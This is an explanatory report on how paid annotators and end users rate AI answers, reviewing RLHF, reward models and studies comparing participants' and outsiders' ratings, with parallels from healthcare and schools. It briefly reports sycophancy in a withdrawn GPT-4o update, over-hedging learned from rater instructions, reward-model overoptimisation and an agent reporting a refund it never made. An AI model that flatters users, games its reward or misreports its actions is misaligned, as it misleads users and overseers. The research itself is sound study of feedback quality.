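# Paid annotators and end users as sources of feedback for AI systems

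## Two kinds of people who rate AI answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A model trained only to do this may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Companies therefore train it further, partly on people's opinions of its answers, such as which of two replies is better or whether a reply deserves a thumbs-up.

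Two groups supply most ratings of AI answers. Paid annotators are contractors or crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) who judge answers, usually under written guidelines. End users come to the assistant with their own needs and can choose whether to rate the help they get. Annotators typically give third-party ratings, which are judgments of exchanges they only read or watched, while users give first-party ratings of exchanges they took part in. Similarly, a hospital can ask patients about their care or send a trained observer to the ward.

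### From a choice to a behaviour

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the assistant drafts two. Letter A is short and courteous, while Letter B is stern and cites a statute. Someone reads both and picks A. That pick is a preference comparison, a choice of the best answer from two or more responses to the same prompt (the text the user typed). Companies collect thousands of these comparisons.

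*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers from the models. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a modest amount of reading produced many comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that is higher for answers raters would probably prefer.

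The number gets its meaning from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two letters, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that a rater picks letter A over letter B depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, it is one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Training starts from rough scores and corrects them pair by pair. If the gap is 1 and the rater picked A, the likelier choice, the correction is a small push of 0.27 towards a wider gap. If the rater picked B, the push is 0.73 towards a narrower one. The pushes cancel when 73 raters in 100 pick A, so the gap settles there. A reward model's scores are in effect a compressed record of how often its raters chose one sort of answer over another,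 and the formula has no term for who those raters were or whether the deposit was theirs.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model, because too much optimization against the reward model can produce answers that it scores highly but people rate poorly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

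Raters' small habits can show up in a model's answers. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had caused this. They had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, so the contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, which would have led the reward model to give hedging high scores.

Companies have since varied this method. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result can often replace a person's opinion, but no such check exists for a letter to a landlord. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.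 The weights the company gives these signals shape the resulting model.

Ratings also decide which model the public gets, so a rating can change the product even if it is never used in training. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down, their side-by-side choices and their patterns of use. Experienced testers inside the company try the model too. Testers and users can disagree, as they did over the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI launched based on users' reactions and withdrew within days. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day A/B tests at Meta on eight successive versions of a model that plays invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team judged the versions by engagement, which it computed from what users did, not from what they said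 about the answers.

### The annotator's job

Paid rating has grown a good deal since Ouyang and colleagues screened their 40 contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some of the company's projects had more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom came through Mercor, a firm that recruits people for AI training. The people who take such work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Contract workers do the same for Meta's chatbots,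 according to *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025).

For each task in Project Lily, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Under one written guide, answers should grasp the user's intent, give accurate help and read as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractor never sees a username, though a summary above the prompt sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. Contractors summarise what the user seems to want because they don't know the user. Someone rating the tenant's two letters, for example, has to guess whether the tenant is moving abroad next week or hopes to rent from the same landlord again.

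Guidelines also tell raters when to skip an item. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply*, a guide for volunteers on the open chatbot project Open Assistant, tells them to skip a reply if they cannot tell whether it is accurate.

Time limits make that kind of care harder. A Guardian report reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater of Google's AI products who had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Salomons, a semi-retired government worker who tried AI training out of curiosity, describes in *digital boss* (2026) timed tasks that passed to someone else when the time ran out. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also covers time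 pressure and unclear evaluation standards. These accounts come from workers with grievances or from their advocates, and none measures how many ratings are worse as a result. Employers do check the work. Cox found that some contractors review the output of others and look for signs that a rater used AI to do the job, which is grounds for dismissal.

### The user's position

Nobody has trained the tenant to rate answers, no guide defines a good letter, and the tenant can close the window without rating the answer. But the tenant knows what the landlord is like, which details in the draft are false and what the request was for. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best experts on answers to their own questions, but add that users have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge consistently. An employer can check whether annotators are paying attention by mixing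 questions with known answers into their tasks, but a platform cannot easily do that with people who bring their own questions.

"Best experts" is somewhat too broad. The tenant knows their own situation best but may not know whether the statute in letter B exists.

Users' opinions reach a company in two forms. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a choice in ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. A user signal is a behaviour that the company interprets as a rating, such as continuing the chat, asking for a new answer or accepting a suggestion. (Nie and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include emoji reactions and written comments.) Signals cover people who would never press a button, but the company has to guess what they mean. Nie and colleagues took a reply within ten minutes as a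 good sign, but a tenant who had asked for a letter to a landlord might reply that fast because the letter pleased them or because it named the wrong landlord. Even after extensive filtering, Nie and colleagues found this kind of data noisy, and they relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators in training.

### Four differences that usually travel together

If annotators and users rate the same answers differently, their ratings alone do not show why, because the two groups differ in at least four ways.

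One difference between raters is whether they wrote the prompt. The person who wrote it knows what it meant. Ouyang and colleagues warned that their contractors, who were not the customers behind the prompts, could have misread the intention. Author-coupled labelling avoids this problem because the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. In independent labelling, someone other than the author rates the answer. Both paid annotators and end users can be author-coupled raters, as long as they rate answers to prompts they wrote. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had contractors write their own prompts when the project began.

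The person who writes a prompt does not always bear the consequences of the answer. A tenant who asks an AI system for a letter to recover a deposit sends the letter and either gets the deposit back or doesn't. A crowdworker who invents the same request for a task has no deposit to lose. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, and they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. Having a stake does not make a rating well informed, though, since the tenant can press thumbs-up weeks before the landlord replies.

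Paid annotators usually also receive instructions. Paying them gives the employer their time and the right to check their work, while the instructions convey the employer's idea of a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors', since the researchers wrote the guidelines. The guidelines put helpfulness first when contractors produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they did the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore rank the same two answers differently at each stage without a change of mind. Not all annotators who receive instructions are paid, however. Open Assistant gave instructions to volunteers.

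The remaining difference is who chooses to give a rating. Annotators rate the answers they are shown, except any they are allowed to skip. Users rate when something prompts them to, and those who do may differ from those who don't in background, mood, or how bad the answer was.

Many raters fall somewhere between paid annotators and end users. Nie and colleagues had some annotators read finished conversations and others chat with a character and rate each reply as it came. Public comparison sites let visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. After the events of April 2025, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. In another study, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four answers to synthetic prompts from a hypothetical user, so none of the raters had the need behind the prompts. Shops and banks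 similarly pay mystery shoppers to pose as customers and report on the service.

| Rater | Whose request is it? | Who lives with the result? | Paid or instructed? | Who decides whether there is a rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator reading a transcript | A stranger's | The stranger | Both | The employer |
| Crowdworker who chats, then rates | The crowdworker's, often made up for the task | Usually nobody | Both | The employer |
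| Participant ranking answers to synthetic prompts | Nobody's | Nobody | Instructed | The researchers |
| User who presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user's | The user | Neither | The user |
| User whose behaviour the company logs | The user's | The user | Neither | The company |
| Volunteer on a public comparison site | The volunteer's, sometimes only a test | Sometimes the volunteer | Neither | The volunteer |
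| Opt-in tester | The tester's | Usually the tester | Usually neither | The tester, by signing up |
| Patient | The patient's | The patient | Neither | The patient, once a form arrives |
| Student | Partly the student's, partly the course's | The student | Neither | The student, unless the form is compulsory |
| Customer | The customer's | The customer | Neither | The customer |
| Mystery shopper | The employer's, from a script | Nobody | Both | The employer |

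The mixed cases are useful because some pairs of rows have several factors in common. An annotator who reads a chat and a crowdworker who had the chat both work for pay under instructions, so a gap between their ratings points to the effect of having written the user's side of the chat, or of having taken part in it. That crowdworker and an ordinary user both wrote their side of the chat, but they differ in their stake in the answer, their pay and their freedom not to rate it, so a gap between their ratings is much harder to trace to one cause.

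Which difference matters may also depend on what the ratings are for. The tenant can judge whether a letter suits this landlord, and someone with time to look it up can judge whether the statute exists, but nobody knows for several weeks whether the letter worked. A company may want ratings to train a reward model, to choose between two candidate models, or to catch sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user when correction or qualification is called for), and a rater who is good for one of these purposes could be bad for another. Studies therefore need to show which of the four differences changes the ratings, by how much, and for which purpose the change is an improvement, rather than whether users or annotators are the better judges overall.

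## When the participant and an outsider judge the same exchange

Researchers can test how taking part in an exchange affects a rating by having one person chat with a system and score it, then having a stranger read the transcript and fill in the same form. Few teams have done this, and most of them paid both people. Pay therefore can't explain a gap between the two ratings, but end users with needs of their own remain mostly untested.

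### Search results judged by the people who searched

Web search companies had this problem long before chatbots. They pay assessors to judge the results for queries from their logs, and an assessor who gets the query "jaguar parts" can only guess what the searcher wanted.

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested whether the person who typed a query judges its results better than other people do. Over 19 weeks, they collected 23,530 queries from a large pool of paid assessors in the United States, who were invited to look through their own Google histories and submit queries they had typed for personal reasons. Later, assessors saw a query above two lists of ten results and picked the list they would prefer if they had typed it. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors, and nothing on the screen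 marked a query as the assessor's own.

A difference between owners' and strangers' votes would not show who was right, so Chouldechova and Mease built pairs in which one list was better. They paired Google's ranking with a reshuffled version, assuming that Google's order is better on average. A vote for the better list scored +1, a vote for the worse list −1, and no preference 0.

Owners had the higher average in all five of these experiments. Their lead was small, between 0.003 and 0.049 points, and it was statistically significant in three of the five. Even a small lead can save a lot of work, though. To show that one list really is better, an experiment needs more than C²/m² assessors, where m is the average score and C is a constant that grows with the spread of the scores. Because m is squared, an average score half as large takes four times as many assessors. These are the smallest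 panels that could have told the two lists apart:

| How the worse list differed from the better one | Owners needed | Other assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 in place of results 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two results from ranks 2–5 swapped with two from ranks 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 moved up to fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
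| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

Memory may have helped the owners, who had already seen Google's results for their queries. In the swap, the move of results 11 and 12, and the missing-word experiment, the better list was Google's real top ten. Using owners cut the panel size by 41% for the swap and 44% for the missing word, but by only 21% and 11% when neither list matched what Google had shown them. Some of the larger reductions may therefore come from owners recognising a list rather than judging it.

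A sixth experiment used a real change that Google was considering. Ordinary assessors had disliked it, but the owners were close to neutral, as were measurements of live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease did not disclose the change or publish the traffic data, so outsiders cannot check this result. However, it is the only one of the six that compares the assessors with real users.

All of this shows a benefit from author-coupled labelling, in which the rater wrote the request. It shows little about the effect of stakes, because the raters were judging searches they no longer needed. Whether the rater wrote the request may also matter less when the aim is to compare whole systems. Chouldechova and Mease cite Ellen Voorhees's 2000 study of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, in which replacing the people who wrote the search topics with other judges made no substantial difference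 to how the systems compared.

### Conversations re-read by strangers

An outsider can misjudge more in a conversation than in a list of links. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) uses iEval, a set of 1,920 short conversations with four chatbots from 2020 and 2021, all much weaker than today's assistants. Paid participants earlier acted out an assigned emotion and situation over six turns of chat, then scored the chatbot for politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense, and gave an overall rating. In October 2023, Svikhnushina and Pu gave the same transcripts and questions to other crowdworkers, three for each rating task.

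The outsiders hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. The outsiders did not match the participants well either. For single conversations, the correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.32, so one set of scores accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each system, the correlation was 0.97.

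Most of the gap between 0.32 and 0.97 comes from how the two figures are calculated, though a company could cite the first as a reason to drop outside annotators or the second as a reason to keep them.

### Why averages agree when single ratings do not

A rater's score for a conversation depends on how good the chatbot generally is, how this conversation went, how strict the rater is, and chance. In a single conversation, strictness and chance can outweigh the chatbot's quality, but over many conversations they mostly cancel out. Each iEval chatbot had 240 conversations about happy situations and 240 about unhappy ones. If strictness and chance move the score of one conversation by about a point, they move the average of 240 by only about 0.06 of a point (1 divided by the square root of 240). Outsiders whose scores are unreliable for each conversation can therefore still rank the chatbots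 correctly, provided the chatbots differ by more than that.

However, the 0.97 correlation comes from very few averages. The significance levels that Svikhnushina and Pu report are consistent with eight data points, which would be four chatbots in two emotional settings. With so few points, one chatbot that is clearly better or worse than the rest can produce a high correlation by itself, and only one chatbot stood out in the outsiders' scores. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared the ranking of the averages instead of their size, the correlation fell to 0.61, which could be chance (p = 0.11).

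Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the raters share. The participants' overall ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, and the size of that effect differed between chatbots. The outsiders' ratings showed neither pattern, even with all 1,920 conversations pooled. A thousand more outsiders would probably have missed both patterns too, because reading a conversation instead of having it seems to hide them.

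How many outsiders does a single conversation need, then? In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five crowdworkers rated each conversation on 18 qualities, such as accuracy, trust and rapport, from the point of view of the person looking for a film. Müller and colleagues defined the reliability of one rating as

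reliability = D / (D + R + E)

where D is how much the conversations really differ from one another, R is how much raters differ in strictness, and E is everything else. Averaging k raters divides R and E by k and leaves D alone. One rating had a reliability of 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. For an average of about five raters, the figures were 0.69 and 0.41. By the same formula, reaching 0.75, the level above which Müller and colleagues call reliability good, would take about seven raters for satisfaction and about 22 for humanness.

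Müller and colleagues also found that many of the 18 scores rose and fell together, with satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the service again matching almost exactly. The outsiders had probably formed one general impression and filled in much of the form from it. The study had no ratings from the people who had the conversations, so its figures show how many outsiders it takes to get a stable opinion, but not whether the participants would agree with it.

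The formula helps to explain the 0.32. An alpha of 0.11 for one rater implies a reliability of about 0.27 for the average of three, and a score that unreliable can't be expected to correlate above about 0.52 with anything. If the 0.32 is for the average of the three outsiders, a very large panel might have reached about 0.6. This rough estimate is close to the 0.59 correlation with participants' scores, for single conversations, that Svikhnushina and Pu got in the same experiment when they had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, score the transcripts under detailed instructions. GPT-4 had the same text as the outsiders and no more information about the participants. Much of the outsiders' shortfall was therefore noise, some of it perhaps from carelessness, since Svikhnushina and Pu had to reject a quarter of the submitted work. The remaining gap, from about 0.6 to 1, is a better measure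 of what a transcript leaves out, though participants' own scores also contain some noise.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, found a similar split between single conversations and whole systems. They used 400 conversations of 30 turns each between 46 students and four chatbots. The students rated their own conversations, and eight other students from the same university, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers rated the transcripts. On overall quality, alpha was 0.23 between the students who had chatted and the crowdworkers, and 0.29 between one crowdworker and another. Crowdworkers thus agreed with participants almost as well as with each other, which again suggests that much of the disagreement would arise between any two people.

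Finch and colleagues then measured the gap between each pair of chatbots relative to the spread of the scores. On the five-point scales, the groups other than the developers rarely differed by more than 0.2 in their estimates of a gap, which would seldom change a conclusion. The developers saw larger gaps than the other groups, but there were only three of them, so this may reflect personal taste. The groups differed more when picking the better of two conversations. This is a concern for AI companies that train on preference comparisons, although those comparisons seldom involve whole conversations.

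The only large comparison with end users comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant and customers rated the ones they talked to. Two 2018 papers on it appear to conflict. As Finch and colleagues recount, Ram and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.93 between customers' ratings of 15 chatbots and Amazon employees' ratings of how engaging and coherent the same chatbots were. Venkatesh and colleagues reported low agreement between customers and employees, but gave no figures. Both could be true if the first result compares ratings of whole chatbots and the second compares ratings of individual conversations, as Finch and colleagues describe them, but nobody can confirm this without the missing figures. Still, a correlation over 15 systems is better evidence than one over eight averages, and the customers had chosen to use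 the product.

### What an outsider cannot see

An outsider has to infer from the transcript how an answer compared with what the user had hoped for.

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, show that outsiders can fail to infer how a participant judged a conversation. They had 39 crowdworkers hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, two models from 2024, about either an emotional experience of their own or a set topic such as the piano. The crowdworkers then rated how much they had liked the conversation and how closely the system's style matched theirs. Three outsiders each re-rated 96 of the conversations and were told to answer as if they were the user. Agreement among the outsiders was low, with alpha below 0.25 on every question.

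The users tended to like a conversation more when they felt the system talked as they did (the correlation was 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for the others). The outsiders' ratings of how well the system matched the user's style did not correlate significantly with the users' own ratings (−0.28 for emotional conversations and 0.01 for the others). Their ratings of how much the user had liked the conversation correlated with the users' at 0.14 and 0.35, respectively.

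In one of these conversations, a user described getting ready to file taxes and the system replied casually, with an "Ah" and a "huh". The user rated the match in style 2 out of 5, while the outsiders' ratings averaged 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user began formally and shifted towards the system's casual tone. That would make the two styles look alike to a reader but not to the user, who had done the adapting.

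The same limit appears in writing that involves no chatbot. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people submit 729 of their own social media posts and mark the emotions in them, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than those who did not, but averaged across the emotions, even they identified only 29% of the cases the writers had marked. The five language models that Li and colleagues tested identified 50% and were wrong no more often when they did name an emotion.

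Some people's feelings are also harder for outsiders to judge than others'. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, analysed 13,226 exchanges between 155 participants and a dialogue system, with five outsiders rating the participant's feelings in each exchange. The spread of the outsiders' ratings was related to the participant's agreeableness, a personality trait. If that holds for chatbots in general, third-party ratings are less trustworthy for some groups of users than for others, and adding raters who all read the same transcript cannot fix that.

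Personalised assistants make the outsider's job even harder. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people judged answers to prompts that spelled out a particular user's preferences. Excluding ties, two people agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They had to read longer answers, keep track of more conditions, and judge on behalf of a user whose tastes they might not share. In a similar test in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of outsiders read two conversations and decided which one the user would have found more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. They agreed in 47.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.19.

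One remedy is to show outsiders what the user typed next. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, took 100 film recommendations from the same collection of human conversations that Müller and colleagues later used. Some crowdworkers saw only the request and the recommendation. Others also saw the next message, where the user might say they had already watched the film or had wanted a different director.

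When the crowdworkers could see the user's next message, their median score for usefulness fell from 70 to 56 out of 100. Without it, they scored usefulness much as they scored relevance, apparently because they could judge usefulness only by whether the recommendation fitted the request. Seeing the user's reaction also raised the correlation between their usefulness scores and two experts' satisfaction ratings from 0.55 to 0.66. The experts were outsiders too, so the higher correlation shows closer agreement with careful readers, not with the person who wanted a film.

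With the follow-up message, agreement on relevance (whether the recommendation fitted the request) dropped from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.57. Some crowdworkers gave high relevance scores to recommendations that missed the request because the person had accepted them anyway, and others marked down a fitting recommendation because the person disliked something else about the film. The follow-up message therefore helps raters judge whether the user was satisfied, but it can mislead them about whether the answer was right, because it includes the user's opinion, which may be mistaken.

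A language model can read far more context than a crowdworker, but this doesn't always let it predict what a user will like. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users judged personalised research reports, and four language models then predicted which outputs each user had liked. The models could see the same papers, actions and highlights as the user, along with six worked examples, but they did no better than a rule that always guesses the more common answer. GPT-4's more promising score of 0.59 in 2023 came from a very different task, guessing whether a role-player found a chatbot pleasant. That task needs mostly the text of the chat, while guessing whether a researcher will find a report useful needs knowledge of the researcher's plans.

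### What a participant cannot see

Participants know what they wanted but often cannot tell whether they got it. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 350 crowdworkers each spent half an hour on a crossword with one of four language models as a partner. These models came before ChatGPT and made errors that current ones would not, so the experiment is useful for what it shows about people. The workers rated the most fluent model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, as clearly the most helpful in all five puzzles. Its users got significantly more letters right in only one puzzle, and significantly fewer in another. Workers rated a smaller model of the same family second most helpful, but its users had the lowest accuracy, with 47% of letters correct against 55% and 56% for the two models that workers found less fluent.

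Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook confident, fluent errors for help. In one chat, a user asked the top-rated model which vice president had resigned, and it wrongly named Richard Nixon. A wrong answer in a crossword will eventually clash with the words that cross it, but a letter to a landlord has no similar check on the statutes it cites.

Participants also seem less alert to contradictions within a conversation. In the experiment by Finch and colleagues, the students who had chatted saw little difference in how often the four chatbots contradicted themselves, with an average gap of 0.13 between any two. The average gap was 0.32 for the outside students and 0.39 for the crowdworkers, and these two groups agreed more with each other on this question than with the participants. Finch and colleagues suggest that someone outside the conversation is less swayed by how it felt. A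 reader can also scroll back, which people seldom do in the middle of a chat.

Participants and outsiders sometimes disagree because they are judging different things. In a second task, Lee and colleagues had people edit summaries drafted by the four models. The editors found the drafts from the model rated highest in the crossword task the most helpful, at 4.20 out of 5 against 3.40 for the smaller model. Outside raters who read the unedited drafts judged 89% of the smaller model's summaries consistent with the source document, but only 65% of the top-rated model's. The smaller model copied more of its wording from the document, which keeps a summary accurate but may make it a dull starting point for an editor. Both sets of ratings could be right, and a company would need to decide whether it was selling drafts or finished summaries to choose between them.

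Reading a conversation as an outsider doesn't reliably show whether the task succeeded either. In *GAUGE* (2026), three outsiders rated how satisfying each conversation was in 150 transcripts of AI agents doing tasks for simulated users. Their ratings agreed well (alpha = 0.79), but an automatic check showed that the task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Ratings of respect, clarity and helpfulness were just as uninformative about success. If an agent politely reports a refund it never made, the conversation reads well to an outsider, and it would read well to the customer too until they found that the money was missing.

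A rater's expertise matters more than whether they took part in the exchange. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), clinically trained raters and crowdworkers judged GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The clinical raters marked replies that endorsed the writer's own account of events and of who was to blame. A majority vote of the crowdworkers missed 40% of these, even though the crowdworkers had not written the posts themselves. They also rated replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friendly ones endorsed the writer's account more often.

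### Where outside ratings hold up

Third-party ratings are good enough to compare systems that differ clearly, provided each has hundreds of rated conversations. The Alexa Prize figure and the small differences that Finch and colleagues found between groups support this. The ratings are much less useful for choosing between two slightly different versions of one model, which is the choice a company more often faces. When differences were slight, the outsiders in iEval could distinguish only one of the four chatbots from the rest, and in the search experiments detecting the smallest difference between lists took well over a thousand assessors of either kind.

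Outsiders are better judges than participants of errors that are visible in the text and can be checked, such as contradictions, invented sources and ignored requests. They need time and knowledge to check these, and the ten-minute limits that some annotators describe may be too short.

A single outsider's rating is nearly useless for determining whether a particular user was satisfied. Using several raters and considering the user's next message helps, but the resulting judgment will probably correlate at most moderately with the user's own. Anyone who needs to know has to ask the user.

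Training a reward model falls in between, because it uses single comparisons but learns from thousands of them. Suppose 73% of the people who had asked for a letter like the tenant's would choose the courteous version, but outsiders guessing at the tenant's wishes choose it only 60% of the time. When these choices are converted into scores, the courteous letter's lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.4. The reward model still scores the right letter higher, and more comparisons will make the estimate of the smaller lead more precise. But if most outsiders favour the stern letter because it looks more thorough, more comparisons will make the wrong ranking more certain. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had caused InstructGPT's hedging. This was probably a shared error of the same kind, and adding more contractors who worked from the same instructions would not have removed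 it.

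## Patients, students and customers compared with trained observers

Hospitals, schools and shops were surveying the people they serve, and sending trained observers to judge the same work, long before AI companies used both kinds of rater. They often have a third measure, such as medical records, test scores or sales, against which researchers can check both groups. If either group would lead to much the same conclusion, the two are substitutes, and an organisation can use whichever is cheaper. If each notices things that the other misses, they are complements.

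### Patients and their medical records

A patient can tell whether a doctor listened, but may not know whether the doctor should have ordered another test. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) covers 236 people aged 65 or over in two American managed-care plans who were at risk of declining health. After 13 months of care, the patients rated it overall and answered questions about how well their doctors communicated. The researchers also checked the care against 207 indicators for 22 conditions, such as pneumonia and heart disease, using medical records and, for some indicators, interviews.

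In a study led by the research organisation RAND, patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average but had received the recommended care only 55% of the time (RAND, 2006). Patients whose care came closer to the recommendations did not give significantly higher ratings, but patients who reported better communication did. This result is more telling than the gap between the two figures, which proves little by itself because the ratings did not measure how much of the recommended care patients had received.

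The link with communication may look stronger than it is, since both scores came from the same patients. Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) note that patients tend to rate a doctor as a whole, so their scores for different behaviours rise and fall together. The lack of a link with technical quality is also uncertain, because ratings clustered near 9 leave little variation to explain, and 236 patients are too few to rule out a weak link. Chang and colleagues advised using both patients' evaluations and independent checks of technical quality.

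*Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia*, a later study with similar results, compares patients' views with an audit of the trusts that treated them. Patients' satisfaction did not correlate significantly with a trust's overall audit rating (0.21). Of the five areas of care in the audit, only care planning correlated significantly with satisfaction (0.27). This may be because patients can see whether they have a care plan, but with five areas tested, one correlation of that size could be due to chance. Patients' ratings of their own outcomes correlated significantly with the overall audit rating (0.33), but this was not clearly different from the 0.21 for satisfaction.

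Patients do not seem to judge doctors' technical skill reliably, even when asked about it directly. Surveys in China often ask patients to rate their doctors' skills, but the answers correlate only weakly with what the medical records show, according to *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*.

### Patients and clinicians judging the same consultation

Patients should do better at judging a doctor's manner, which they experience directly. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, filmed consultations at 13 general practices in England. Each patient answered, straight afterwards, seven questions such as how well the doctor had listened. Four physicians experienced in teaching communication skills later watched 56 of the films and scored each on 12 aspects. Because 94% of patients nationally answer "good" or "very good"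 to every question of this kind, the researchers recruited practices with low scores. In half of the 56 consultations, the patient had rated at least one thing as less than good.

The patients' scores correlated with the clinicians' average at 0.29, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The correlation between outsiders' and participants' ratings of the iEval chatbot conversations was about as weak, but noise in the outsiders' ratings explains less of the weakness here. The four clinicians' average was fairly reliable, at 0.77, and correcting for its noise raises the correlation only to 0.33. Noise in the patients' scores may explain more, since only one patient could rate each consultation.

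Patients disagreed with the clinicians more often about poor consultations than about good ones. In the third of consultations that the clinicians rated highest, 15 of 18 patients gave scores of 75 or more out of 100, compared with 8 of 19 in the third rated lowest. A low score from a patient was therefore a fairly good sign of poor communication, but a high score was a poor guide to quality. The most common patient score was 100, given by 21 of the 56 patients, while the clinicians' averages never went above 6.8 out of 10.

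Burt and colleagues think some patients noticed poor communication but held back from criticising it. In earlier interview studies, patients made excuses for poor care or avoided complaining about people they depended on. Alternatively, patients and clinicians may have different ideas of a good consultation. The patients knew their history with the practice and whether they had understood the doctor, while the clinicians knew professional standards and saw only the film. If politeness explains the high scores, the problem may be smaller for chatbots, since users don't have to face them again at the next appointment.

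Averaging can still make patients' ratings useful for comparing doctors. Burt and colleagues simulated 100 doctors and found that the average rating from 30 patients per doctor correlated at 0.97 with the doctor's skill. The simulation assumes that generous and harsh patients are spread evenly across doctors. In practice they may not be, so hospitals adjust their scores for the mix of patients.

### Students and trained classroom observers

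A much larger comparison comes from American schools. The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, collected student surveys, lesson videos and test scores from the classes of nearly 3,000 teachers who volunteered. The foundation's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) covers 1,333 of them, who taught maths or English in grades 4 to 8 (ages 9 to 14). It draws on 7,491 videos and data from more than 44,500 students.

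The project trained more than 900 observers, most with years of teaching experience, to score the videos using five scoring guides. Training took 17 to 25 hours for most guides, according to a shorter MET project brief from the same year. Trainees then took a test in which they scored videos that experts had already scored, and about 77% passed. Observers took a smaller test at the start of every shift, and those who failed it twice could not score videos that day.

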